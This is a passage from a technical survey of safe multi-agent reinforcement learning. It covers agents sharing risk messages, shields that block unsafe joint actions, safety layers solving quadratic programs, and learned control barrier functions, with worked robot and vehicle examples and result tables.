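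*Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* shows how several agents can search for a target without a central controller, even though they must all use the same target. Each agent finds the smallest target at which it would itself be safe. If a higher target never makes any agent less safe, the largest of these individual targets is safe for the whole team.

Both approaches depend on the learned estimate of the worst future violation. Where that estimate is too low, the agents will treat a state as safe even though they can no longer avoid a violation.

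### Agents that warn one another

The methods so far change what the agents learn from but not what they know when they act, so they don't help when a shelf hides one robot from another. Patel and Truong's Co2PO lets agents post short messages on a shared "blackboard" when they expect trouble.

At each step, every agent estimates from its own observations how likely it is to incur a cost in the next few steps. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the agent posts a summary of its state, a learned description of what it intends to do, a number indicating whether it will yield, and the estimate. Each of the other agents reads up to three messages, chosen by how similar the sender's state is to its own. The threshold adjusts so that agents post about 5% of the time. The agents learn to predict costs from what happened later in each training run. The usual multiplier enforces the cost budget.

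On the four tasks with a speed limit, the return of Co2PO's best policy within the budget was 6.5% to 7.9% higher than that of MAPPO-Lagrangian's. Patel and Truong also tested versions with parts removed. The table gives the best return within the budget on two of the tasks.

| Version | Half-cheetah, two agents | Ant, four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full Co2PO | 2,054 | 1,468 |
| No blackboard | 1,907 | 1,365 |
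| Agents post at every step | 1,915 | 1,284 |
| No training to predict costs | 1,936 | 566 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1,904 | 1,374 |

Without the blackboard, Co2PO did about as well as MAPPO-Lagrangian, which suggests that the messages account for the gain. On the half-cheetah, agents that posted all the time did no better than agents without a blackboard, and on the ant they did worse. The agents therefore seem to benefit from messages only if most of the messages are relevant.

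The improvement came with many more violations during training. Co2PO's cost peaked at 126 to 154 on these tasks, five to six times the budget, while MAPPO-Lagrangian's never exceeded 4. MAPPO-Lagrangian was within the budget at the first evaluation, after 16,000 steps, but Co2PO took between 1.6 and 2.8 million steps to get there. Co2PO is therefore suitable only for training in a simulator, as Patel and Truong acknowledge when they write that it targets safety at deployment.

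There is little evidence that messages prevent joint hazards. In the speed-limit tasks, the agents that exchange messages are joints of the same robot. Co2PO also beat MAPPO-Lagrangian in the easiest navigation task, but every method had a cost of zero there, including those without constraints, so the result is not evidence about safety. In the two navigation tasks with real hazards, Co2PO exceeded the budget in every evaluation episode, as did all the other methods.

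Patel and Truong haven't tested how well Co2PO works with larger teams. Constrained training in general becomes harder as agents are added. If every pair of robots has its own collision limit, a team of 100 requires 4,950 multipliers, and many of those pairs will meet too rarely for the algorithm to estimate their collision rates. A single limit for the team requires only one multiplier, but the designers must then divide the cost among the agents. MACPO has the added difficulty that it updates agents one after another, so 100 agents require 100 successive updates in each iteration.

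## Shields that block unsafe joint actions

Agents that learn from penalties have to break the specification a few times before they learn to follow it. A *shield* is a separate component that checks the agents' actions before they take effect and blocks the unsafe ones. Designers compute it in advance from the specification and a model of the environment, so it can protect the agents starting with the first step of training. It can also stay in place after release.

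*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer et al., 2024) describes two main ways to connect a shield to a learner. In *pre-shielding*, the agents can choose only from a list of safe actions. In *post-shielding*, they choose freely, and the shield replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

### Building a shield for a corridor

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues extended shielding from one agent to several. In their example, a blue agent stands in cell 3 of a six-cell corridor and an orange agent in cell 4. At each time step, each agent moves left, moves right or stays. An agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching either end and loses 1 for a collision. Building the shield takes six steps.

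1. **Make a coarse model.** It needs only what matters for collisions. Here that is the distance d, which is blue's cell number minus orange's, and the way each joint action changes it. At the start d is −1, and if blue stays while orange moves left, d becomes 0. The model contains no rewards, so the agents still have to learn the task.
2. **Write the specification.** The agents must never share a cell, run into each other or swap cells. In linear temporal logic, with blue's action first, this is □¬(d = 0, or d = −1 and the joint action is (stay, left), (right, left) or (right, stay)), plus the mirror image of the last part for d = 1.
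3. **Turn the model and the specification into automata.** The combined automaton tracks both the distance and whether the agents have broken the rule.
4. **Treat the combined automaton as a game.** One player is the environment, which picks the next observation from those the model allows. The other player is the whole team, which answers with a joint action. The team wins if it never breaks the rule.
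5. **Find the winning region.** Start with all the states in which the rule is unbroken. Remove any state in which some observation leaves the team with no joint action that stays inside the set. Repeat until nothing changes. From the states that remain, the team can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does.
6. **Build the shield.** It lets a joint action through if the next state is in the winning region. Otherwise it substitutes a safe joint action that changes as few agents' actions as possible, and each agent whose action it changed receives a fixed penalty.

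If blue stays and orange moves left at the start, the shield changes the joint action to (stay, stay) and orange loses 1. The shield also blocks joint actions that the formula doesn't list. For example, when the agents are two cells apart and move towards each other, they land in the same cell, so the game excludes that joint action.

The winning region is a controlled invariant set, like the set of states in which a car is far enough back to brake. In the corridor, it includes every state without a collision, because both agents can always stay where they are. It would be smaller if the agents had momentum.

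Changing as few actions as possible isn't always the gentlest correction. Suppose two agents in neighbouring cells move towards each other. If the shield stops only one, the other runs into it. To prevent the collision by changing a single action, the shield must make one agent reverse while the other follows it. Stopping both would be gentler, but it changes two actions. For heavy robots, designers may prefer a rule that favours stopping.

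### Results on grid maps and in navigation

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested shields on four grid maps where two agents have to reach their targets without colliding. The agents used CQ-learning, in which each agent takes the other into account only where conflicts have occurred. The table gives averages over ten runs after 1,000 training episodes. "Factored" means several smaller shields, each covering a 3 × 3 block of the map.

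| Map | Shortest route | Steps, no shield | Steps, central shield | Steps, factored shields | Collisions, no shield | Collisions, either kind of shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 13.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.9 | 28.4 | 30.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| SUNY | 10 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The central shield removed all collisions and shortened the routes on three of the four maps. On the MIT map, however, the simpler method of letting two agents learn independently, without a shield, did best, with 20.8 steps and no collisions in the tests. The same method had between 12 and 73 collisions on the other three maps. Raising its collision penalty did not make it reliably safe, and on two maps the agents stopped pursuing their targets to avoid the penalty.

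A second set of tests used MADDPG, a neural-network algorithm with centralised training and decentralised execution, to train four agents in an open space. Over 20,000 training episodes, agents without a shield collided about 207 times in a task where their paths crossed and 14,419 times in one where they had to swap sides. With factored shields, they never collided in either task. However, the unshielded agents earned more reward in the swapping task.

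### Why a single shield gets too large

A central shield has to consider every joint action in every combination of the agents' states. On a map with 100 free cells and five actions per agent, two agents have 10,000 combinations of positions and 25 joint actions, or 250,000 cases. Four agents have 62.5 billion cases. Tracking distances instead of positions reduces the number of cases, but it still grows exponentially with the number of agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on their maps.

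More detailed specifications also increase the number of states. Enforcing the two-minute waiting limit at the warehouse crossing with one-second steps requires adding a timer with 121 values to the model for each robot. For two robots, the timers multiply the number of states by 121², or 14,641.

*Factored shields* divide the map into regions, so each shield has to monitor only the agents that can be in its region at once. In the corridor, one shield could cover cells 1 to 3 and another cells 4 to 6. An agent can cross the border only if both shields allow it. If orange tries to enter cell 3 while blue stays there, the first shield blocks the move and orange has to remain in cell 4. The second shield must therefore keep other agents out of cell 4 until orange has left.

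Border checks can cause unnecessary delays. Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe two agents crossing a border between two regions in single file. The first region's shield has no information about whether the agent in front will be allowed into the next region, so it stops the one behind, even though the move would have been safe. This may be why routes on the four maps were up to two steps longer with factored shields than with a central one.

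Xiao and colleagues remove the fixed borders with *dynamic shielding*. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states the agent can reach in the next k steps. When agents come close together, their shields merge into one that checks their joint action, and this shield splits again when they move apart. In simulations on six grid maps and two navigation tasks, Xiao and colleagues report higher rewards and fewer steps than with the comparison methods.

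Dynamic shields have two weaknesses. If all the agents gather in one place, the shields merge into a single central shield just when the team most needs a quick answer. Because they look only k steps ahead, they can also miss a collision that is already unavoidable. Suppose the car that needed 40 m to stop from 20 m/s is 38 m from a stationary queue. It will hit the queue even if it brakes immediately, but it covers only 37.5 m in the first three seconds, so a three-second look-ahead detects no collision.

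The method's model of the environment can also be learned from data instead of supplied by the designers. The agents collect this data by taking random actions before a shield protects them, so this stage should be run in a simulator.

### What agents lose when they act separately

Central and merged shields check the agents' choices together, so the agents have to communicate before every step. If they can't, each agent needs its own list of permitted actions, or *mask*. Every combination of permitted actions must then be safe, because nothing checks the combination the agents choose.

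At the junction, every joint action except (go, go) is safe. If each car's mask allows only actions that are safe whatever the other car does, the only joint action left is (wait, wait), and the cars never move.

No pair of separate masks allows exactly the three safe joint actions, because if both masks include "go", they also allow (go, go). The best safe option with separate masks is to let one car choose freely and make the other wait.

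### Giving one agent right of way

In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Melcer, Amato and Tripakis convert a central shield into a separate mask for each agent. For each situation, their algorithm picks one safe joint action and then tries to add actions for each agent in turn. It keeps an action only if every resulting combination is safe.

At the junction, the algorithm might start from (wait, wait). Adding "go" for car A allows (go, wait), which is safe, so A may go. Adding "go" for car B would also allow (go, go), so B has to wait. A has right of way only because the algorithm tried A first. Once A has crossed, B's mask can include "go".

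A shield may also store information from earlier steps, such as which robot is due a turn. The algorithm therefore rejects any action that would leave an agent unable to work out the shield's next state from its own observations.

On the same four grid maps, the central shield allowed an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions, and the separate masks allowed 22.07. The masks are stricter when the agents are close together, which is when they need to coordinate. The averages understate this effect because they include all the situations in which the agents are far apart and almost any joint action is safe.

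Melcer and colleagues conclude that neither kind of shield consistently did better. That seems right for fixed starting positions. With random starts, however, the separate masks had lower average returns on two maps, with 80.3 compared with 88.4 on Pentagon and 73.1 compared with 78.1 on SUNY. Variation between runs would not easily explain these differences. No collisions occurred with either kind of shield.

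They also tested agents that had momentum and could see their relative positions but not their speeds. With random starts, unshielded agents broke the rules about 116 times in 100 episodes. Agents with separate masks never broke them, because the shields could infer the speeds from successive positions. The masked agents also earned more reward, 80.5 compared with 33.2.

The conversion took less than 30 seconds for the grid maps, but it requires an existing central shield. It therefore solves the communication problem but not the exponential growth.

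### Promises in a fixed order

In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) replace the central shield with a small shield for each agent. They compute each shield from only what its agent observes, and let the agents rely on one another's guarantees.

Their main example is a line of cars that must keep every gap above 0 and below 200 m. Each car sees its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. Making each car responsible for the gap in front of it fails, because no shield can guarantee that a car in the middle will keep that gap within the limits. The car behind might run into it and bring it to a halt, after which it can no longer control the gap.

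The solution is to establish the guarantees one car at a time, starting at the back. The last car has nobody behind it, so its shield can guarantee the gap in front without any assumptions about other agents' shields. That guarantee means the next car won't be hit from behind, which is enough for its shield to guarantee its own gap, and so on up the line. Each shield relies only on guarantees already established, so the argument can't become circular.

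Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a central shield for three cars, but the computation was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. When they reduced the maximum gap from 200 m to 50 m, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For a line of ten cars with the full 200 m limit, they needed to compute only one shield, which took 6.5 seconds, because all nine controlled cars could use it.

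The shields also make training easier. Because they prevent a car from being hit from behind, the cars behind it don't affect what it learns. Designers can therefore train the cars one at a time, starting from the front. Each car learns behind a car whose policy is already final, so it doesn't have to adapt to a partner that keeps changing. Brorholt and colleagues call this *cascading learning*.

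In the ten-car test, the cost was the sum of all the gaps over 100 seconds, so lower was better:

| Method | Total cost | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Shields, random driving | 71,871 | 80 m |
| Shields, cascading learning | 26,435 | 29 m |
| MAPPO without shields, best policy | 16,854 | 19 m |

The best MAPPO policy kept smaller gaps at the risk of crashing. Many other MAPPO runs had costs above 100,000, mostly from penalties for safety violations. A single central policy for all the cars, with the same shields, did only slightly better than random driving.

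In a second test, ten chemical production units had to buy or share material without overflowing, and two of them also had to avoid running empty. Cascading learning reduced the cost to 172, compared with 291 for the best MAPPO result and 292 for a central policy.

A drawback of cascading learning is that each agent minimises its own cost and ignores the effect on agents that train later. The designers also have to find the guarantees by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art". Some problems have no natural order, and at the junction the designers would have to choose which car comes first.

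### Promises that depend on each other

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) lets agents rely on one another without placing them in an order. A *contract* gives each agent one obligation, written in temporal logic. At the junction, if car B's obligation is always to wait, car A's mask can allow "go".

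Obligations can also be circular. Suppose two robots meet in an aisle with two lanes, and each promises to keep moving along its own lane. Each can do this only if the other stays out of its lane, so neither promise can be established before the other. Checking each promise by simply assuming the other is a mistake, because both can pass that check and still fail in practice.

The method avoids this mistake by checking the whole contract at once:

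1. Check that the obligations together imply the team's specification.
2. Start with all the states in which no agent has broken its obligation.
3. Remove any state for which there is no set of masks, one per agent, such that every combination of permitted actions leads back into the set.
4. Repeat the third step until nothing changes, then certify the contract if the starting state is still in the set.

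If the team starts in this set and every agent obeys its mask, every later state is also in the set. Each agent therefore always meets its obligation, so the team never violates the specification.

Several contracts may pass, and some lead to better teamwork than others. During training, a simple selection rule tries each certified contract for a block of five or ten episodes. It then chooses the contract C with the highest value of

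μ + β√(log(1 + N)/n),

where μ is the team's average return under C, n is the number of blocks it has run under C, and N is the number of blocks in total. Older blocks count for less, because the agents keep improving. The second term, whose size β sets, favours contracts that the team hasn't tried recently. The team changes contracts only between episodes, and every contract on the list has passed the check, so the search itself can't cause a violation. But there is no proof that the rule settles on the best contract, and the best safe behaviour is out of reach if no contract on the list permits it.

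Adalat and colleagues compared 15 algorithms in six environments. The table shows how many contracts they checked.

| Environment | Learning agents | Contracts checked | Contracts certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of cars | 2 | 12,001 | 22 |
| Connecting routes on a grid | 2 | 4,097 | 81 |
| Trains on a single track | 2 | 4,097 | 337 |
| Collecting food together | 2 | 4,097 | 390 |
| Doors with pressure plates | 3 | 2 | 1 |
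| Warehouse queue | 2 | 1,369 | 16 |

In the pressure-plate task, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through. The runner must always have a way back. Masks that account for every action a teammate might take keep the runner out of the doorways, because a holder could leave its plate. The certified contract requires the holders to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner can go through.

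No ordinary set of separate masks could enforce the specification in this task, the warehouse queue, or the route task. In the other three environments, where such masks existed, teams using contracts earned more reward than teams using masks, and nearly as much as a shielded team under central control.

These results show that contracts can recover the coordination that separate masks lose. They are weaker evidence about large teams, because the environments have only two or three learning agents. The check also covers the states of the whole team, so, like a central shield, it grows exponentially with team size. Brorholt and colleagues' method handles more agents, but it requires an order among the agents, and each agent must be able to check the guarantees from its own observations.

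### Agents that see different things

Masks are harder to compute when the agents don't share the same information. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) gives an example with two agents and two actions. In one state the agents must choose the same action, and in another they must choose different ones, but only the first agent can tell which state they are in. If the designers fix the first agent's action, the second doesn't know whether to match it. The designers can avoid this problem by fixing the second agent's action instead, because the first can always adapt.

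No algorithm can decide for every such problem whether separate shields exist. Melcer and colleagues use a SAT solver to find masks that work together. The solver looks for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. Their method always finishes, but it sometimes reports failure when a shield exists.

That method bases each agent's mask only on its current observation. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) adds memory. The designers describe a sequence of safe states for the team. Each agent's local shield then tracks every situation that fits what the agent has observed so far, and permits only actions safe in all of them. Even agents that see nothing can avoid each other by following a sequence agreed in advance and counting the steps.

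The table gives results for agents that move at random on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles. The shielded agents use the less cautious of two shields that Yang and Yoshida tested.

| Agents | How far they see | Collision | No safe action found | All reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no shield | – | 73% | – | 27% |
| 2, shield | 0 cells | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2, shield | 1 cell | 0% | 0% | 91% |
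| 2, shield | 2 cells | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 3, no shield | – | 97% | – | 3% |
| 3, shield | 1 cell | 0% | 41% | 26% |
| 3, shield | 2 cells | 0% | 2% | 53% |

The shields eliminated collisions, but when agents had poor vision, the shields often could not find an action that was sure to be safe. A real robot must still do something, and even stopping may be unsafe. For two agents, seeing one cell ahead solved the problem, so better sensors can matter more than a better shield. The more cautious shield always found an action, but mostly by keeping the agents in place. With that shield, two agents that could see two cells reached their targets in only 5% of runs.

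### Shields that accept some risk

If wheels can slip or brakes can fail, there may be no action that is certain to be safe. A *probabilistic shield* permits actions whose risk is below a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy can achieve from s′. If every action exceeds the threshold, their shield permits the least risky ones.

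The threshold limits the risk of each action, calculated assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards, so it doesn't limit the risk of a whole episode. Suppose an agent repeatedly takes a shortcut with a 1% chance of slipping off a ledge. A shield with a 1% threshold permits this every time, but the chance of slipping at least once reaches 63% over 100 shortcuts. Designers who want a limit per episode have to set a much lower threshold or include the accumulated risk in the state.

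Pranger and Könighofer tested thresholds of 1% and 0.1% in a grid where an agent could slip into lava. With either threshold, the agent soon earned a high reward and fell in only a few times. Without a shield, it also learned the task reasonably well but kept falling in throughout training.

### Agents outside the designers' control

The separate masks and contracts described so far all depend on every agent obeying its own shield, which a person or another company's robot won't do. Pranger and Könighofer's software can treat such outsiders as opponents who always choose the most dangerous action available. The resulting guarantee holds whatever the outsiders do, as long as the model includes all their possible actions.

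In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by another agent on patrol. It quickly learned to do this with a shield and a risk threshold of zero, but never learned to avoid the patrol without a shield.

Assuming the worst about other cars makes a car wait longer at a junction. If a stranger's car might drive on at any moment, car A can't go until the stranger is too far away to reach the junction in time. Fixed duties, such as those in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, let designers make less pessimistic assumptions, but these hold only if the stranger follows the rules.

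In Pranger and Könighofer's games, only one player acts in each state, so designers have to represent simultaneous choices as turns, and the order of those turns matters. If the stranger moves first in the model, car A's shield can respond to a decision that the real car hasn't seen yet, and it may permit A to go when it shouldn't. Letting A move first avoids this error.

The software currently lists every state explicitly, which limits it to small problems. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis learn the shield itself, without a model or a specification, for cooperative agents that observe everything. This could help where nobody can write a model, but the shield may be wrong about situations missing from its training data.

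### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee of a computed shield depends on four assumptions, and each one fails in a different way:

| Assumption | Example of a failure | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
| The model is correct | A robot skids on a wet floor | The team reaches a state that the model ruled out |
| The specification is complete | Robots that wait for the crossing block a fire exit | The shield's log is clean, but incident reports are not |
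| The team starts in a safe state | After a power cut, both robots restart inside the crossing | The shield finds no safe action at the first step |
| Teammates keep their obligations | A robot returns from repair without its shield | The other robots' logs are clean, but they may run out of permitted actions |

It is easy to make mistakes in the model. In the corridor, suppose blue tries to move left from cell 1 while orange moves left from cell 2. The wall stops blue, and orange runs into blue. A model that tracks only the distance between the agents and assumes that every move succeeds would predict that they stay one cell apart, so the shield would allow the moves. Melcer and colleagues (2022) report writing several versions of their models with "subtle but serious bugs" before they got them right. Designers can catch many such errors before they cause harm by checking whether the model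 allows each observed change of state, even when nothing has gone wrong.

A shield blocks only the joint actions its specification prohibits, so its records won't show hazards the specification omits. Here too, designers need evidence from outside the system to find them.

An unsafe start is the easiest failure to detect, unless the shield hides it by falling back on the least risky action. The shield then keeps running without its safety guarantee, so it should record every fallback and alert someone.

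The other robots can detect a broken obligation by running its automaton themselves, if they can observe what the obligation refers to. In the pressure-plate task, a runner that can see the plates would know at once that a holder has left, though the runner might already be on the wrong side of the door. A robot that has lost its shield may also be more dangerous than one that never had a shield, because if it trained with pre-shielding, it never tried the blocked actions and could not learn that they were harmful.

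## Safety layers and barrier functions for continuous control

A shield can check actions one by one when an agent has only a few, such as left, right and stay. Speed, steering and acceleration vary continuously, so a shield can't check every possible action. A *safety filter* instead calculates which actions the specification permits and replaces the agents' proposed action with the nearest permitted one.

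### The nearest permitted action

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, introduced such a filter for a single agent, called a *safety layer*. It predicts how an action will change each quantity that has a limit, such as a temperature or the distance to an obstacle. Let c(s) be this quantity in state s and C its upper limit. (To enforce a minimum distance, take c as minus the distance.) The prediction for the next state s′ is

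c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a,

where g(s) contains one number for each component of the action a. A neural network learns g(s) from recorded steps. Dalal and colleagues used 1,000 episodes of random actions for each of their tasks.

The safety layer then solves a *quadratic program*, which minimises a squared distance subject to linear constraints:

minimise ‖a − proposal‖² subject to cₖ(s) + gₖ(s)·a ≤ Cₖ for every constraint k.

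In a team, the action a is the joint action of all the agents. Suppose two warehouse robots face each other in an aisle, 1.0 m apart, and must keep a gap of at least 0.5 m. Each proposes to advance 0.4 m in the next step. If they advance by a₁ and a₂, the new gap is 1.0 − a₁ − a₂, so the constraint is a₁ + a₂ ≤ 0.5. The proposals add up to 0.8 m, 0.3 m over the limit. The nearest permitted joint action reduces both by 0.15 m, so each robot advances 0.25 m.

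This calculation requires both proposals. If the robots can't communicate and each can advance up to 0.5 m per step, each has to allow for the other advancing the full 0.5 m, which uses up all the available space, so neither can move. A fixed even split, the simplest form of responsibility share, would let each advance 0.25 m without communicating. But it would limit a robot that proposes to advance 0.4 m to 0.25 m even when the other proposes only 0.1 m and the two proposals are safe together.

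The nearest joint action isn't always the most sensible one. Suppose the gap is 0.8 m, robot A proposes to advance 0.4 m and robot B proposes to stay. The program moves A forward 0.35 m and makes B reverse 0.05 m to make room. Designers can prevent this by giving changes to B's action more weight or by forbidding B to reverse.

### When no action meets every constraint

Dalal and colleagues replaced the program with a short formula by assuming that a solution exists and that at most one constraint affects it. That is often reasonable for one robot avoiding obstacles, because usually only one obstacle is closest. In a team, several constraints can apply at once and conflict. Suppose robot B is in an aisle between two broken-down robots, A and C, and is 0.40 m from A and 0.45 m from C. B can't keep 0.5 m from both, and a formula that corrects only the worse violation would push it towards C.

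Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, extended the safety layer to teams and dealt with such conflicts by adding *slack variables*. Each slack variable εₖ is the amount by which the program may exceed constraint k, at a price ρ per unit:

minimise ‖a − proposal‖² + ρ(ε₁ + … + ε_K)

subject to cₖ(s) + gₖ(s)·a ≤ Cₖ + εₖ and εₖ ≥ 0 for every k.

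If ρ is high enough, the program uses slack only when the original constraints have no solution. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues set ρ to 1,000 by judgement because calculating the exact threshold takes too long.

Suppose the two robots in the aisle are 0.3 m apart and each can retreat at most 0.05 m per step. They need to retreat a combined 0.2 m but can manage only 0.1 m, so the original program has no solution. With slack, both retreat as far as they can and the gap grows to 0.4 m.

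The experiments used three simulated agents that had to reach targets on a plane without colliding. The agents trained with MADDPG for 8,000 episodes, with ten random seeds. In normal conditions, the safety layer prevented all collisions, with or without slack. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues then made the task harder, either by disturbing the agents at random after every step or by allowing unsafe starting positions. The table gives averages over the runs, with 100 test episodes per run.

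| Condition | Safety layer | Collisions in training | Collisions in testing | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | None | 194,844 | 1,500 | −92 |
| Disturbance | Without slack | 112,190 | 678 | −90 |
| Disturbance | With slack | 3,899 | 41 | −87 |
| Unsafe start | None | 174,267 | 1,387 | −94 |
| Unsafe start | Without slack | 27,210 | 137 | −84 |
| Unsafe start | With slack | 3,977 | 53 | −136 |

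Without slack, the program had no solution at some point in 57% of episodes with disturbances and 21% of those with unsafe starts, and the layer then couldn't correct the agents' proposed actions. With slack, the agents had about 98% fewer collisions in training than agents with no safety layer, but they still collided 41 times in 100 test episodes, which is far from safe. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues conclude that the safety layer doesn't stop agents from learning the task, but with unsafe starts the version with slack earned clearly less reward.

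A program with slack always returns an answer, so it can fail without anyone noticing. Designers should record how much slack it uses.

The published algorithm also adds exploration noise after the safety layer corrects the actions. In the aisle, the corrected actions bring the robots exactly to the minimum gap, so noise that moves them closer breaks the constraint. Adding the noise to the proposed actions before the safety layer corrects them is safer.

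### Control barrier functions

A safety layer of this kind checks constraints only one step ahead. A moving robot can satisfy every constraint at the next step and still be going too fast to stop before it violates one later. Garg and colleagues therefore class linearised safety layers as heuristics without formal guarantees.

A *control barrier function* adds a limit on how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe region. Let h(x) be a function of the team's state x that is non-negative in the safe region and negative outside it. In continuous time, h is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, the agents have an available control for which

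dh/dt ≥ −αh(x),

where α is a positive constant. (The general definition replaces αh with any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0.) The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. Even if h falls as fast as the condition allows, it follows the curve h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. A team that starts inside the safe region and always meets the condition therefore stays inside, which makes the region a controlled invariant set.

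In discrete time, the condition is

h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − a)h(xₜ), with a between 0 and 1.

Applying it repeatedly gives h(xₜ) ≥ (1 − a)ᵗh(x₀), which is never negative if the team starts safe.

For the two robots in the aisle, let h be the gap minus 0.5 m, so h is 0.5 at the start. With a = 1, the condition requires only that the next gap be at least 0.5 m, as the safety layer did. With a = 0.3, h may fall no lower than 0.35 in this step, so the robots can advance a combined 0.15 m now and 0.105 m in the next step, slowing down as they get closer.

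For many robots, the controls affect dh/dt linearly, so the filter can use the same kind of quadratic program as before, with the barrier condition as its constraint. Unlike the learned safety layer, this version requires a model of how the robots move.

### Allowing for limited brakes

Many functions that separate safe states from unsafe ones don't qualify as control barrier functions, because the agents can't always meet the condition. Suppose a robot is approaching a parked one at speed v, can brake at a rate of at most b, and is a distance d from the minimum gap. If the designers choose h = d, the condition limits the speed to αd. To follow this limit as d shrinks, the robot has to brake at a rate of αv. When v is greater than b/α, its brakes aren't strong enough, and the program has no solution.

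Subtracting the stopping distance solves this problem:

h = d − v²/(2b).

When the robot brakes as hard as it can, its remaining distance and its stopping distance both shrink at the rate v, so h stays constant and the condition always holds.

Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, apply a similar idea to teams of vehicles that can steer. Their filter predicts what would happen if every vehicle braked to a standstill along its route. The value of the barrier is the smallest safety margin in that prediction. Since the vehicles can always carry out this braking plan, the filter always has a safe control available.

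Xu and colleagues also use the vehicles' exact rectangular shapes. Many earlier filters treat each robot as a disc, but a disc that covers a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide is almost 5 m across, wider than a traffic lane. In simulations based on recordings of 1,264 human-driven vehicles at a roundabout, learned policies with the new filter cut the median travel time by 14% without any collisions. The guarantee assumes that all vehicles move exactly as the model predicts, cooperate, and broadcast their states and routes without delay.

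### Pairs and neighbourhoods

To prevent collisions in a larger team, designers usually define one barrier for each pair of robots, such as the distance between them minus the minimum allowed. Twenty robots have 190 such pairs. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) found that a single program for the whole team took 0.3 ms for three agents and 16.9 ms for twenty. The robots have to choose a new action every 50 ms, and the program can't start until it has every robot's state and proposed action.

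Alternatively, each robot can solve its own small optimization problem and keep to half of the approach permitted for each pair. Xu and colleagues point out that this split is exact only in continuous time. Over a finite time step, the movements of two turning vehicles interact, so the pair can break the joint condition even when each vehicle keeps to its half.

With a graph-based barrier, each robot calculates a barrier value using only its own state and those of the robots within its sensing range. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines a team as safe when every one of these neighbourhoods is safe. All the robots can use the same function, whatever the size of the team. The value can jump when a new neighbour comes into range, which may violate the barrier condition even if no robot has acted unsafely. To prevent this, the function can give each neighbour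 a weight that falls to zero with distance.

### Learning the barrier with the policy

Designing a valid barrier by hand is difficult, so researchers often train a neural network to represent it. Garg and colleagues describe the usual approach, which penalises the network for three kinds of error:

- giving an unsafe state a positive value;
- giving a negative value to a state from which the agents can stay safe;
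- breaking the barrier condition, with a penalty of max(0, −dh/dt − αh).

Without the penalty for negative values in safe states, the network could classify almost every state as unsafe. Even with all three penalties, training covers only a sample of states, so a low error on that sample does not guarantee a low error on the rest.

*Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) derives the barrier from the agents' own policy. Its method, DGPPO, estimates the safety value function V(x), the lowest safety margin the agents will reach from state x under their current policy. (The paper uses the opposite sign, so its safe values are negative.) After each step, this minimum no longer includes the state the agents just left, so V can only stay the same or rise. V therefore meets the barrier condition wherever it is non-negative,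 and the agents can learn it from experience without a model of how they move.

Each round of training has three steps:

1. Run the policy with its usual randomness to collect experience of the task, and again without randomness to estimate V.
2. For each action taken in the random runs, check whether V at the next state is at least (1 − a) times its current value, with a = 0.3.
3. If it is, adjust the policy to do the task better. If not, ignore the task and make that action less likely, in proportion to the violation.

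After training, each agent acts on its own observations without a filter.

Zhang and colleagues tested DGPPO on seven simulated tasks with three agents, using three seeds and 32 starting positions for each. In every task, close to 100% of agents stayed safe for the whole run, and DGPPO outperformed the other methods that were as safe. It used the same settings throughout, while fixed penalties and MAPPO-Lagrangian tended to favour either safety or task performance, depending on their settings. DGPPO also did well with five and seven agents on the only task they tried with larger teams.

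These safety rates count agents, so the share of runs without any violation can be lower.

In further tests, replacing the learned barrier with the current safety margin (h = d) lowered the safety rate by about 15% on one transport task, because the current margin doesn't show whether the agents can still stop. Setting a to 1.2, outside the permitted range, also made the agents unsafe.

The extra runs without randomness double the amount of simulation. DGPPO also doesn't cover environments that respond randomly to actions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee requires the barrier condition to hold in every state, which is hard to achieve with a learned policy.

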